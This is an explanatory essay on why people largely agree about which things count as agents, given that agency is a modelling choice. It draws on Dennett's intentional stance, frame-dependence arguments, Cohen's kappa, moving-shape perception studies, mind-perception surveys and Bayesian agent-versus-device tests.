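# Why people agree on which things are agents, if agency is a modelling choice

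## Agency as a modelling choice, and the puzzle of agreement

An agent is a system that an observer describes as pursuing goals using information about its surroundings. Nearly everyone agrees that a dog hunting for the bone it buried is an agent and that a stone rolling down a hill is not. The definition includes an observer, who may be a person, an animal or a program, because many philosophers and AI researchers hold that calling something an agent is a modelling choice. On this view, someone chooses to describe a system as an agent because the description is useful, and the facts alone do not force that choice.

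If they are right, it is easy to see why people sometimes disagree. One customer thinks the clerk at the counter is scheming to get rid of her, while the next in line thinks he is just following a script. It is harder to see why people mostly agree. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2023) points out in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* that anyone who takes agency to be an objective property has to explain why observers differ. Taking it to be subjective accounts for the differences, but then one has to explain why nearly everybody regards humans, but not rocks, as agents. Even people who disagree about a hard case tend to agree on which arguments should shift someone's opinion, and in which direction.

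Wentworth does not mean this as an objection. He thinks the modelling-choice view is basically correct, and incomplete.

### Crabs and dice

The crabs in Wentworth's title are an analogy based on carcinisation, the repeated evolution of a crab-like shape in separate lineages. He imagines an early biologist who assumes that these similar animals share a crab-like ancestor. That would explain their similarity but make any deep differences surprising. Genetic evidence then shows that the similar bodies depend on quite different genes, or that the animals differ by more mutations with no effect on the body than could have accumulated since the supposed ancestor. The biologist gives up the idea of a crab-like common ancestor, and now expects the differences but needs another explanation for the shared shape.

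The crab comparison is an imperfect fit for human observers. The crabs' resemblance became puzzling only after the biologist had ruled out a common crab-like ancestor, and nobody has ruled out a shared inheritance as the reason people agree about agents. People all belong to one species and inherit much the same brain, so they may see agents in the same places because they inherited the same way of seeing. The comparison fits better for observers with no recent common ancestry, such as a person and a program.

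Wentworth's other main parallel is with probability. On the frequentist view, a probability is how often an outcome occurs when an experiment is repeated many times. On the Bayesian view, it is a degree of belief that depends on the believer's model and information, so two people can assign different probabilities to the same event without either making a mistake. Yet people broadly agree that a six-sided die comes up 2 about a sixth of the time. They also share the less obvious expectation that what has happened often before will keep happening often.

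The rules of Bayesian probability allow a person to grow less confident of tomorrow's sunrise with every morning that comes. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn of ten red and ten black without putting any back. After five reds in a row, five of the remaining fifteen balls are red, so the chance of another red has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. A person who thought of sunrises as draws from a fixed stock would reason the same way. Wentworth's point is that people somehow end up without such a model.

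He warns that how much people agree is an empirical matter, and that they might agree surprisingly little. He suspects this is the case for "consciousness", a word that different people seem to use for quite different things. He adds that anyone who checks should ask for examples rather than definitions, because people are bad at defining their own concepts. Two people may give conflicting definitions of "agent" and still sort dogs, stones and thermostats the same way.

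### Predicting a stone, a thermostat and a chess program

The modelling-choice view owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked what people do when they predict a thing's behaviour. One approach, which he calls the physical stance, is to work out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. This is the obvious way to predict where a stone on a slope will stop, which is determined by its mass and shape, the gradient and the friction.

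In the intentional stance, as Dennett (1981) describes it in *True Believers*, the predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The design stance falls between the physical and intentional stances, and assumes that a thing will do what it is designed to do. Most people predict what an alarm clock will do this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

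A thermostat can be described from any of these stances. From the physical stance, a metal strip cools, bends and closes a contact. From the intentional stance, as Bennett puts it in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the thermostat perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. Either description lets us predict that the heating will come on. An engineer who understands the strip loses nothing by dropping the talk of wanting, and Dennett calls that talk a handy and mostly harmless crutch for people with less mechanical aptitude.

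Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, illustrates the difference between the stances with three ways an opponent could try to predict a chess program's next move. The opponent could in principle trace the machine's electrical state from one move to the next, but this is hopeless in practice. Following the program's instructions line by line would also work in principle, but by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way. The remaining method is to work out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the program has, and expect the program to make it. This often fails to single out one move, but it narrows the options considerably, because a typical position has very many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

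Anyone can take the intentional stance towards the stone as well. Dennett makes the point with the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. But everyone knew this beforehand and picked the beliefs and desires to fit, so the exercise adds no predictive power. Bennett looks for the gain in how such descriptions group behaviours. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and he doubts that a physiological account would show anything those behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack. The description "It is looking for food" does group them.

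In the 1971 paper, Dennett seems fairly relaxed about how subjective this makes agency. A thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it, and the choice of strategy is pragmatic, so one person can be a chess program's opponent today and its repairman tomorrow, and change stance accordingly. By 1981 he had become wary of readers who took him to mean that anything goes. He still held that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but he added that how well it works for those who adopt it is an objective fact. This matters for the puzzle of agreement because two people who both want to beat a chess program, and who both lack the time to trace its code, will probably end up treating it as an agent without consulting each other.

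### Reference frames

A more recent argument comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs use rewards to learn which actions to take. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a definition due largely to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. A system has agency if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues claim that checking each condition requires a commitment that the system itself does not determine. The reference frame is the set of these commitments, one for each condition. Their running example is again a thermostat.

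An observer of a thermostat could draw the system's boundary around the box on the wall, or include the boiler, or also include the person who turns the dial. This choice can decide whether there is any goal-directed behaviour to find. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, shows this with a thought experiment from physics. She ties goals to falling entropy, which here means that many possible starting states lead to only a few final ones. A gas fills two chambers, and a demon at a door between them lets molecules pass only from right to left. Wherever the molecules began, they finish on the left, and an observer who watches only the gas could fairly say that it "wants" to shrink. For an observer who counts the demon's memory as part of the system, different starting states no longer lead to the same few final ones, because the memory holds a record of where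 each molecule came from. The same seems to apply to heating. A room settles at 20 degrees from many different starting temperatures, but this narrowing disappears once the system includes the spent fuel and the waste heat.

Whether the thermostat is the source of its own action depends on the causal variables in the observer's model. If the model includes only the temperature of the room and the state of the switch, the thermostat appears to be the source of the switching. Adding the hand that set the dial and the bending of the metal strip makes the switching look like one step in a process that began elsewhere. Abel and colleagues compare a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball, where the action plainly did not start in the wall, with a bird that flaps its wings. They rely for the general point on a causal method for finding agents published in 2023 by Kenton and colleagues, who note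 that its results depend on the choice of variables.

Goals cause trouble because they come too cheaply. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees" perfectly, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. There is an exact version of this in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out from a system's behaviour what reward it is maximising. Call the system's rule for choosing actions its policy, π, and score a policy by the total reward that it can expect:

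V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is zero in every situation, then V(π) = 0 for every policy, so whatever the system does is optimal. Observation alone can therefore never rule out a reward of zero. To say that a working thermostat pursues a goal in some meaningful sense, an observer needs a further principle for preferring some goals to others. One candidate is Dennett's, which is to ask how useful the goal is for explaining what the system does.

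That leaves adaptation. The thermostat's output changes when the room cools, so it adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation. But it follows one fixed rule and always gives the same output at the same temperature, so an observer who counts only changes in the rule itself will say that it does not adapt. A thermostat that learned the household's habits and moved its own set point would meet this stricter standard. Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to.

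Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They offer no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof that agency depends on one. They also leave open how to choose a frame, although they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as the test.

The puzzle of agreement arises from that last gap. The paper repeatedly calls the choice of frame arbitrary, but its examples support only the weaker claim that many systems have at least two plausible frames that lead to different verdicts. Some frames could still be far better than others. Speed also depends on a frame, and a passenger on a train and a friend on the platform don't disagree about how fast the luggage is moving once each says what they are measuring against. If agency is like that, frame-dependence does little to explain agreement or to threaten it. The question becomes why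 people who have never heard of reference frames pick ones that lead them to the same verdicts about stones and dogs.

### Three things "subjective" can mean

Some of the surprise in Wentworth's puzzle comes from the word "subjective", which covers at least three different claims.

One claim is that the label "agent" is part of the observer's model and not an extra component of the thing itself. Wentworth relies on this modest claim when he says that high-level abstractions live in the mind and not in the territory. A reader who commented on his post objected that by this standard an orange is subjective too, since anyone who sees one is ignorant of its exact arrangement of atoms. The reader also mentioned heat, which people once took variously for a motion, a gas or a liquid, and which turned out to exist regardless of what anyone thought. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and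 it shows that this claim has little to do with disagreement. Two people can each have the concept "orange" in their heads and always agree on which things are oranges. How separate minds come to build similar models still needs explaining, but that is true of every word they share.

A stronger claim is that the right label depends on the observer's abilities and aims. The engineer has no use for the thermostat's "beliefs", but her neighbour does. Someone playing against a chess program needs to know its goals, while someone repairing the machine needs its wiring diagram. If so, people with similar abilities and aims should usually agree, and agreement should break down where these differ. Most people are about equally bad at computing what a dog's neurons will do next and about equally interested in whether it will bite, so broad agreement about dogs is roughly what one would predict. This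 leaves a milder puzzle about how far the similarity extends and whether it is enough to explain the agreement people actually show.

The strongest claim is that any labelling is as good as any other, which makes agreement hardest to explain. If two observers sorted twenty things into agents and non-agents by tossing a fair coin for each, the chance that they would produce the same list is 1 in 2²⁰, or a little less than one in a million. Real observers need not choose at random, and they can agree even when no option is better, as everyone in a given country drives on the same side of the road. But under this claim, their agreement would have to come entirely from the observers themselves, through their biology or their habit of copying one another, rather than from any difference between dogs and stones.

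Probably none of these authors holds the strongest claim. Dennett rejects it outright. Abel and colleagues come close to it in using the word "arbitrary", but they propose predictive power as a test for frames, so they probably don't think all frames are equally good. Samengo gives observers as much freedom as anyone, comparing them to tailors who cut agents out of the world, but even she says that seeing intentions behind everything leads to poor predictions.

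### Four candidate explanations

Four explanations of the agreement are on offer:

- Shared evidence: observers may start with different priors (the probabilities they give to hypotheses before seeing anything), but they watch the same behaviour, and by a Bayesian test for agents it pushes them towards the same verdict.
- Shared evolved cognition: people inherit a readiness to see an agent whenever certain cues appear, such as a thing that starts to move unaided.
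- Structure in the world: the behaviour of some systems contains patterns that a description in terms of goals captures cheaply, patterns that Dennett thinks even Martians able to predict every particle would miss if they never used such a description.
- Social learning: children pick up from parents, teachers and the language around them which things to talk about as agents.

Wentworth leans towards explaining the agreement by real structure in the world. He says the usual answer to puzzles like this is that people recognise such structure because doing so helps with a wide range of goals, but he leaves describing the structure for another occasion. The explanations can be combined, and some probably depend on each other. For example, an inherited readiness to see agents may exist only because ancestors who noticed a real pattern in predators' behaviour lived longer than those who did not.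 Similarly, a child who learns from her parents that the thermostat is not really trying to do anything must already know what trying looks like.

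## Measuring how far observers agree

The four explanations would be easier to compare if it were clear how much people agree. If they agreed about little beyond dogs and stones, almost any of the four could explain it, but agreement about beetles, robots and cartoon triangles would be harder to explain.

A researcher can measure agreement by having several people sort a list of things into agents and non-agents, then calculating how much more often their answers match than they would by chance. The result depends heavily on how the researcher words the question, and even more on which things are on the list.

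### What to ask

A researcher should ask people to classify examples rather than define "agent", as Wentworth advises in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, because people may not apply their own definitions consistently. Someone might define an agent as anything that makes choices, then call an ant an agent but a chess program a mere machine.

Researchers often fail to separate three questions that people can answer independently: whether a thing is an agent, what it wants, and whether it is conscious. Two walkers who watch a fox cross a field may agree that it is an agent but disagree about whether it is hunting or running away. Two chess players may agree that a program is trying to win a queen but disagree about whether it feels anything. Answers are especially hard to interpret when the only survey question is whether something "has a mind", because one respondent may be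 thinking about whether it can plan and another about whether it can feel pain.

### Cohen's kappa

Two observers who toss a fair coin for every item will still match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this kind of luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two observers' answers match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. To find pₑ, suppose the first observer calls a share a of the items agents, the second calls a share b of them agents, and each scatters those answers at random. Both then say "agent" with probability ab, and both say "not an agent" with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so:

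pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Kappa is 1 when the observers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Two imaginary observers sort 50 animals and 50 stones and agree on 98 of them. Each calls 50 items agents, so pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96. The same observers then sort 100 borderline items, such as beetles, thermostats and chatbots. Each again calls 50 items agents, but they agree on only 60, and kappa falls to (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

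| Items | Both say agent | Both say non-agent | Only the first says agent | Only the second says agent | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 animals and 50 stones | 49 | 49 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 100 borderline items | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| All 200 together | 79 | 79 | 21 | 21 | 0.58 |

The observers have the same concepts in every row. If a share s of the list is borderline items, and the answers keep the proportions in the table, kappa is 0.96 − 0.76s. A researcher could therefore report any kappa from 0.2 to 0.96 by choosing s, without either observer changing their mind.

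A larger sample would not help, because it is unclear what the sample should represent. A list of nouns drawn from a dictionary would include many abstractions, and a list of everything a person met in a day would be mostly furniture. Even stones are not clear non-agents everywhere, because people in some cultures count certain stones, plants and spirits as agents. The best option is probably to fix the list in advance and report a separate kappa for each kind of item.

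Kappa can also be low when observers agree on almost everything, if nearly every answer is the same. Suppose two observers sort 100 things, mostly stones, and each calls two of them agents, with no overlap. They match on 96 items. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so kappa is about −0.02. If both say "not an agent" every time, pₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. The list therefore needs a fair number of both agents and non-agents, as the observers judge them.

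### Triangles that fight

The classic evidence comes from a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures. They showed it twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. Their only instruction to the 34 women in the first group was to write down what happened in the picture.

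Thirty-three of them described living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically one in which a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight. The one observer who didn't describe living beings wrote about a solid triangle entering a rectangle, but even she called the triangle "he" towards the end.

This comes close to a direct measure of agreement about whether something is an agent, because the instructions did not suggest that the shapes were alive. But the kappa for these data depends on what counts as an item. If the whole film is a single item, both viewers saw living beings in 528 of the 561 possible pairs, or 94%. Because 97% of viewers gave that answer, about 94% of pairs would be expected to match by chance, so kappa is roughly zero. The moving parts of the film can also be treated as separate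 items. All 33 women who saw living beings described the triangles and the disc as moving the door, and none described the door as moving them. If that means they took the door for a mere object, any two of them sorted the four parts identically, and their kappa is 1.

Heider and Simmel told the 36 women in the second group to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. Their answers can't show whether people see agents unprompted, but they show how far people agree about what the agents want and what they are like. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. They agreed less about the cause of the fight. Eighteen thought two men were fighting over a woman, while 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's character. One woman saw an angry mother whose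 two children had come home late. Every report included a fight, but this is partly because one of the questions was why the two triangles fought. The first group's reports of a fight are better evidence, because nobody had mentioned a fight to them.

The third group, 44 women, watched the film backwards. Again, nearly all of them (42) saw human actions, but their stories varied so much that Heider and Simmel did not try to count them. In one, a man struggles with Evil and Fate; in another, an executioner comes to a prisoner's cell; in a third, parents argue over a child. So people can agree that they are watching agents but disagree widely about what those agents are doing. The third group's result is weaker evidence of spontaneous agreement than the first group's 33 out of 34, because these women had to say what kind of person each shape was.

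The basic result has held up with newer material. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* repeated the experiment some 75 years later, with 66 people writing narratives about 32 new coloured videos. They too described the shapes in social terms without prompting, though how much they did so varied by person and by video. The researchers had designed all 32 videos to depict social plots, so these too were among the easier cases.

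In 2000, the psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé developed a set of animations that covers more of the range. In some, the shapes interact, for example by dancing together or surprising each other, and in others they are meant to drift at random. Researchers usually label each animation "social" or "non-social" and mark viewers right or wrong against the label. But even people without autism differ on which animations seem social, as The Transmitter's *People’s perceptions of social animations don’t always square with researchers’ labels* reports. Varrier and Finn, in *Seeing social*, object to this marking and treat what a viewer sees as subjective. They used a large set of brain scans from people who watched such animations and said whether they saw a social interaction or random motion.

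Those two answers leave out agents that don't interact. If a viewer sees two shapes each pursuing its own goal, it is not obvious which answer she should give. Viewers could therefore disagree about these animations while agreeing completely about which shapes are agents.

### Reading intentions in Berlin and the Amazon

Heider and Simmel's viewers may have agreed because they grew up on the same stories about bullies and sweethearts. Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, tested whether people from very different cultures interpret movement the same way. They compared adults in Berlin with Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

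The clips came from a computer game. Two German-speaking players in separate rooms each steered an arrowhead around a shared screen, with instructions to act out one of six kinds of interaction: chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing. A third player watched and guessed which it was. All three earned one Deutschmark for every correct guess, so the first two had a reason to make their movements clear.

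Ten groups produced 240 clips, 40 of each kind. Barrett and colleagues kept only the four of each kind that people had judged most accurately in preliminary tests, and so discarded nine clips in ten, including the ambiguous ones. Twelve other adults in Berlin identified the intention correctly 75% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing among six options. They did best on chasing, at 88%, and worst on guarding, at 63%.

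For the comparison with the Shuar, the researchers used shorter clips of dots and only four kinds of interaction. Viewers chose between two answers for each clip, such as "chasing" or "playing", so guessing would give 50%. The 40 German adults got 80% right and the 23 Shuar adults 79%, although the Shuar participants had almost no experience with computers and many were surprised to see dots moving on a screen. The two groups also made similar mistakes. When "playing" was the wrong answer, the Germans chose it 29% of the time and the Shuar 35%, the highest error rate in both groups. "Chasing" came next, at 23% and 25%.

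These figures measure accuracy, meaning how often a viewer's answer matched what the players had tried to act out. Agreement between viewers could be higher or lower. Two people who each get 80% right on a two-way choice agree on every clip if they get the same clips wrong, and on only 60% of clips if they never get the same one wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of clips, which gives a kappa of 0.36 when both answers are equally common. Viewers' similar pattern of mistakes suggests that actual agreement is higher than this, but that pattern is for kinds of interaction, not individual clips.

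The study also provides little evidence about whether people see agents in the first place, because every available answer named an intention. A viewer who saw only drifting dots would still have had to pick one, and might have done quite well from speed alone, since the chasing arrowheads averaged about 740 pixels per second and the following ones about 137. Most viewers probably did see agents, given how natural the displays look, but that is an inference from their scores. Barrett and colleagues treat their conclusion about universality as tentative because they compared only two cultures.

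*Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures* reports a similar study of the Kreung, another people remote from Western culture. They watched Western point-light displays, which reduce a moving person to a few bright dots. The viewers recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride more often than chance would predict, but not love. Because the dots trace a human body, this too is evidence about how people read an agent's state of mind once they have recognised it as an agent.

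### Rating dogs, robots and God

Surveys can cover things that a film of moving shapes cannot show. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, used 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man, a fetus, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, a sociable robot called Kismet, God, and the respondent. In each online survey, respondents answered one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities and six about personal judgments, such as which character the respondent would rather save from destruction. Respondents completed 2,399 surveys.

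The researchers averaged the answers for each character and looked for capacities whose scores rose and fell together. They found two groups, which they called Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while Agency included self-control, morality, memory and planning. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience, so respondents on average seem to have thought of God as able to plan but not to feel hungry. This supports keeping questions about agency separate from questions about consciousness.

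The survey's Agency differs from being an agent, because it includes the ability to tell right from wrong, while desire, described in the survey as longing or hoping for things, belongs mainly to Experience. A frog that catches a fly is using information about where the fly is to pursue a goal, but nobody would expect the frog to score well on morality. The survey question closest to being an agent is about planning, which covers "making plans and working toward" a goal.

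The survey shows even less about how far individuals agree. The two groups of capacities account for 97% of the variation, which sounds like near-unanimity, but this is variation in the averages. There were 24 different questions, so each average rests on about 100 surveys, and averages over that many people can be very stable even when the people barely agree. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how this happens:

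R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the typical correlation between two people's ratings, and R is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of n people each. If r is only 0.1 and n is 100, R is 10 / 10.9, or about 0.92.

The same caution applies to the animacy ratings that psychologists publish for nouns, which are usually averages over a few dozen people. With 30 raters and a modest correlation of 0.3 between individuals, the averages would have a reliability of about 0.93. That is enough for choosing words for a memory experiment, but any two raters could still sort the nouns differently. Animacy also differs slightly from agency, since it involves being alive, as an oak tree is and a chess program is not.

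Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) takes these averages as a sign that people disagree about whether the fetus and a man in a persistent vegetative state can experience anything, since both came out somewhere in the middle on Experience. People may well disagree, but a middling average doesn't show it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 if half the respondents put the fetus at the top and half at the bottom, but also if everyone puts it exactly in the middle.

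Respondents also compared characters only with one another, so two people could rank the chimpanzee above the frog and the frog above the robot, yet draw the line between agents and non-agents in different places. To calculate a kappa, a researcher would have to ask each person whether each thing is an agent, keep the individual answers, and include objects such as stones.

A later study had people judge one thing at a time, and in more places. According to UMass Amherst, the Stanford anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann led the team of anthropologists and psychologists behind it. They questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu about humans, animals and other entities, asking, for example, whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. In all five countries, among both adults and children, answers about cognitive abilities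 varied separately from answers about bodily sensations. Social and emotional abilities were grouped with the body in some countries, with the mind in others, and treated as a separate category in the rest.

This is evidence that people in different cultures divide up mental life in partly similar ways. Whether they attribute it to the same things is a separate question. Suppose one person says that beetles can remember, think and choose, and that robots can do none of these, while another says the opposite. Both treat the three abilities as going together, so an analysis of which answers vary together would find the same structure in each person's answers, even though they disagree about every item.

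Research on how people think about animals and children bears even less directly on the question. Nelder et al. (2026) studied how children, adolescents and adults in 33 communities view animals' thoughts and feelings, and how similar they consider these to human ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow* describes research in which people in six countries held similar views about the order in which a child's abilities appear, with perception early and reflection late. Someone could share those views without having a settled opinion on whether a thermostat is an agent.

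### Differences between individuals

The survey of 13 characters contains some evidence about who disagrees with whom. Gray and colleagues split their respondents in nine ways, such as by sex, age, religious belief and political party, and compared how the two groups in each split rated each character on Experience and Agency. Of the 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about 12 would be expected by chance alone.

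Belief in an afterlife made the most visible difference. Respondents with a stronger belief gave more Agency to God, and less to the girl, the woman, the man, the infant, the dog, the chimpanzee and themselves. These differences may all come from disagreement about God, because the ratings were comparisons, and a respondent who ranks God higher automatically ranks everyone else lower against God. The political differences are harder to explain this way. Republicans saw more Agency than Democrats did in the fetus as well as in God, and less in the robot, the girl, the chimpanzee and the woman, but not less in the man.

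Other researchers have measured how readily people see human qualities in nonhuman things. The best-known scale is a questionnaire that the psychologists Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley published in 2010. Its 15 questions ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, things like how far the wind has intentions, a fish has free will or the ocean has consciousness. People's totals differ, so some are more inclined than others to see minds around them.

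A total on this scale is an awkward measure of agreement about agency. It adds answers about intentions to answers about consciousness and emotion, and two people can reach the same total even if one gives high marks to animals and the other to machines. A difference in totals may also make people's disagreement look larger than it is. If one person gives a dog 9, a beetle 5 and a stone 0, and another gives them 7, 3 and 0, they rank the three identically. If both had to answer yes or no using the same cutoff, they would differ about the beetle only if the cutoff fell between 3 and 5, and about the dog only if it fell between 7 and 9.

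Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) write that people's perceptions of a single entity's mind can "vary tremendously". Their examples of ambiguous cases are a fetus, a patient in a persistent vegetative state and the computer Watson. A list of only such cases would give a low kappa, much as the borderline items did for the two imaginary observers, but we shouldn't expect the same figure for dogs and stones.

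Recent work on moving shapes gets round part of this problem by varying the items in small, known steps. Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, argue that hand-made animations are usually so plainly social or non-social that nearly everyone gives the same answer, which hides real differences between people. They generated their clips by program instead. In one experiment, one dot pursued another, and the program let the pursuer stray from the direct line by up to a set angle θ. The researchers defined the directness of the chase as:

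directness = (180 − θ) / 180

A pursuer with a directness of 1 heads straight for its target. At 0.5 it can veer off by up to 90 degrees, and below that it sometimes moves away. Participants in the United States and Britain watched six-second clips at seven levels of directness, and after each one moved a slider between "moving independently" and "chasing". Each person's answers, plotted against directness, form a curve. Some trends were common to the whole group, but the exact shape of the curve varied from person to person. When participants came back about ten weeks later, their curves were much the same, so the differences between people were not just due to careless answering.

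Curves like these show where two people disagree, which a single kappa cannot. If one viewer starts to see a chase at a directness of 0.4 and another at 0.6, they agree about every clip below 0.4 and above 0.6, and disagree about every clip in between. They could seem to agree completely or not at all, depending on which clips the researcher used.

The method has limits as a measure of agreement about agency. Dots that are "moving independently" could still be two agents ignoring each other, so the curves show when people see a chase, not when they first see an agent. The method also needs a quantity that the experimenter can increase gradually, and there is no obvious one that runs from stones through thermostats to dogs.

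## Explaining agreement by shared evidence

Perhaps people agree about dogs and stones because they have seen similar behaviour and reasoned sensibly about it. One person may expect to find agents everywhere and another almost nowhere, but a dog does many things that are hard to explain unless it is pursuing a goal. If both people see enough of this, they should reach the same verdict, much as two gamblers with different initial suspicions about a die will agree that it is loaded after enough throws.

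This explanation requires a way to get from something's behaviour to a judgement about whether it is an agent. Bayes' rule provides one, and a small example shows when it leads observers to agree and when it doesn't.

### A path around a wall

An object moves across a grid one square at a time, up, down, left or right. An observer considers two hypotheses. On the agent hypothesis, the object is trying to reach a certain square, and at each step it makes the best move towards that square with probability 0.9. On the device hypothesis, it moves right with probability 0.9 at every step. Under both hypotheses, each of the other three moves has probability 1/30.

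Bayes' rule says how the observer's odds should change after seeing the moves:

P(agent | moves) / P(device | moves) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(moves | agent) / P(moves | device)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the moves than the other did.

Suppose first that the target is ten squares to the right with nothing in the way, and the object makes ten moves to the right. Both hypotheses give this path a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An observer whose prior for "agent" was 0.5 stays at 0.5, and one whose prior was 0.001 stays at 0.001. They still disagree as much as before, even though both saw the same behaviour and updated correctly.

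Now suppose the target is six squares to the right, and walls leave only one shortest route: two moves up, six right and two down. The object takes this route, and the six moves to the right still favour neither hypothesis. Each of the four detour moves has probability 0.9 if the object is an agent and 1/30 if it is a device, a ratio of 27. Together, the four moves favour the agent hypothesis by a ratio of 27⁴, or 531,441.

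| Detour moves seen | Likelihood ratio | Observer with prior 0.5 | Observer with prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 27 | 0.964 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 729 | 0.999 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 19,683 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 531,441 | 0.999998 | 0.998 |

The first observer's odds are 999 times the second's at both the start and the end. The observers agree only because the evidence makes both of them so nearly certain that the difference no longer matters.

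The example also suggests that people should agree easily about things they often see meet obstacles. A ball rolling down a smooth slope and a ball trying to get to the bottom look the same until something gets in the way. Dogs meet obstacles all day and go round them, so people who watch dogs share plenty of evidence for treating them as agents.

### Two families of hypotheses

Real observers have far more than two hypotheses. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the same idea into a general test by comparing two large families of hypotheses. At each step, the observed system receives an input x and returns an output y. A device is a rule that maps the history of inputs and outputs directly to a probability for each possible next output. To describe an agent, the observer instead specifies a goal, as a utility function u, and assumes that the system mostly chooses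 the outputs that best serve that goal.

The observer then averages over each family:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

In the first line, d(y | x) is the probability that device d gives to the outputs actually seen, and w_d is the observer's prior for that device. In the second, π_u is the behaviour expected of an agent with goal u, and w_u is the prior for that goal. The weights in each line add up to 1. If the observer starts by giving each family a probability of one half, Bayes' rule becomes:

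P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone could be described as wanting to reach the ground, but this would not explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because its switching rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The third is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that maps a board position to a move without looking ahead. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore count as an agent on this test even if it only reacts.

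### Six paths on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in the square ahead. Four possible last moves and six kinds of square make 24 situations, which allow 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) fixed rules. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both families allowed for occasional departures from the rule or the best move.

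The researchers steered the triangle along paths they chose and calculated how well each family predicted those paths. The table gives the negative logarithm of each family's likelihood, so a lower number means a better prediction. A gap of g between the two numbers means odds of e^g to 1 in favour of the family with the lower number, and the gap of 6.9 in the second row means odds of about 940 to 1.

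| Path | Devices | Agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then off to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably device |

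Most of the verdicts look sensible. The triangle that turns at walls counts as a device because a very simple rule gives the same path, though it could pass for something that wants to avoid walls. (For this path the published posterior does not match the published likelihoods, although both favour a device.) The triangle that wastes 30 steps still counts as an agent, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that few devices would get there.

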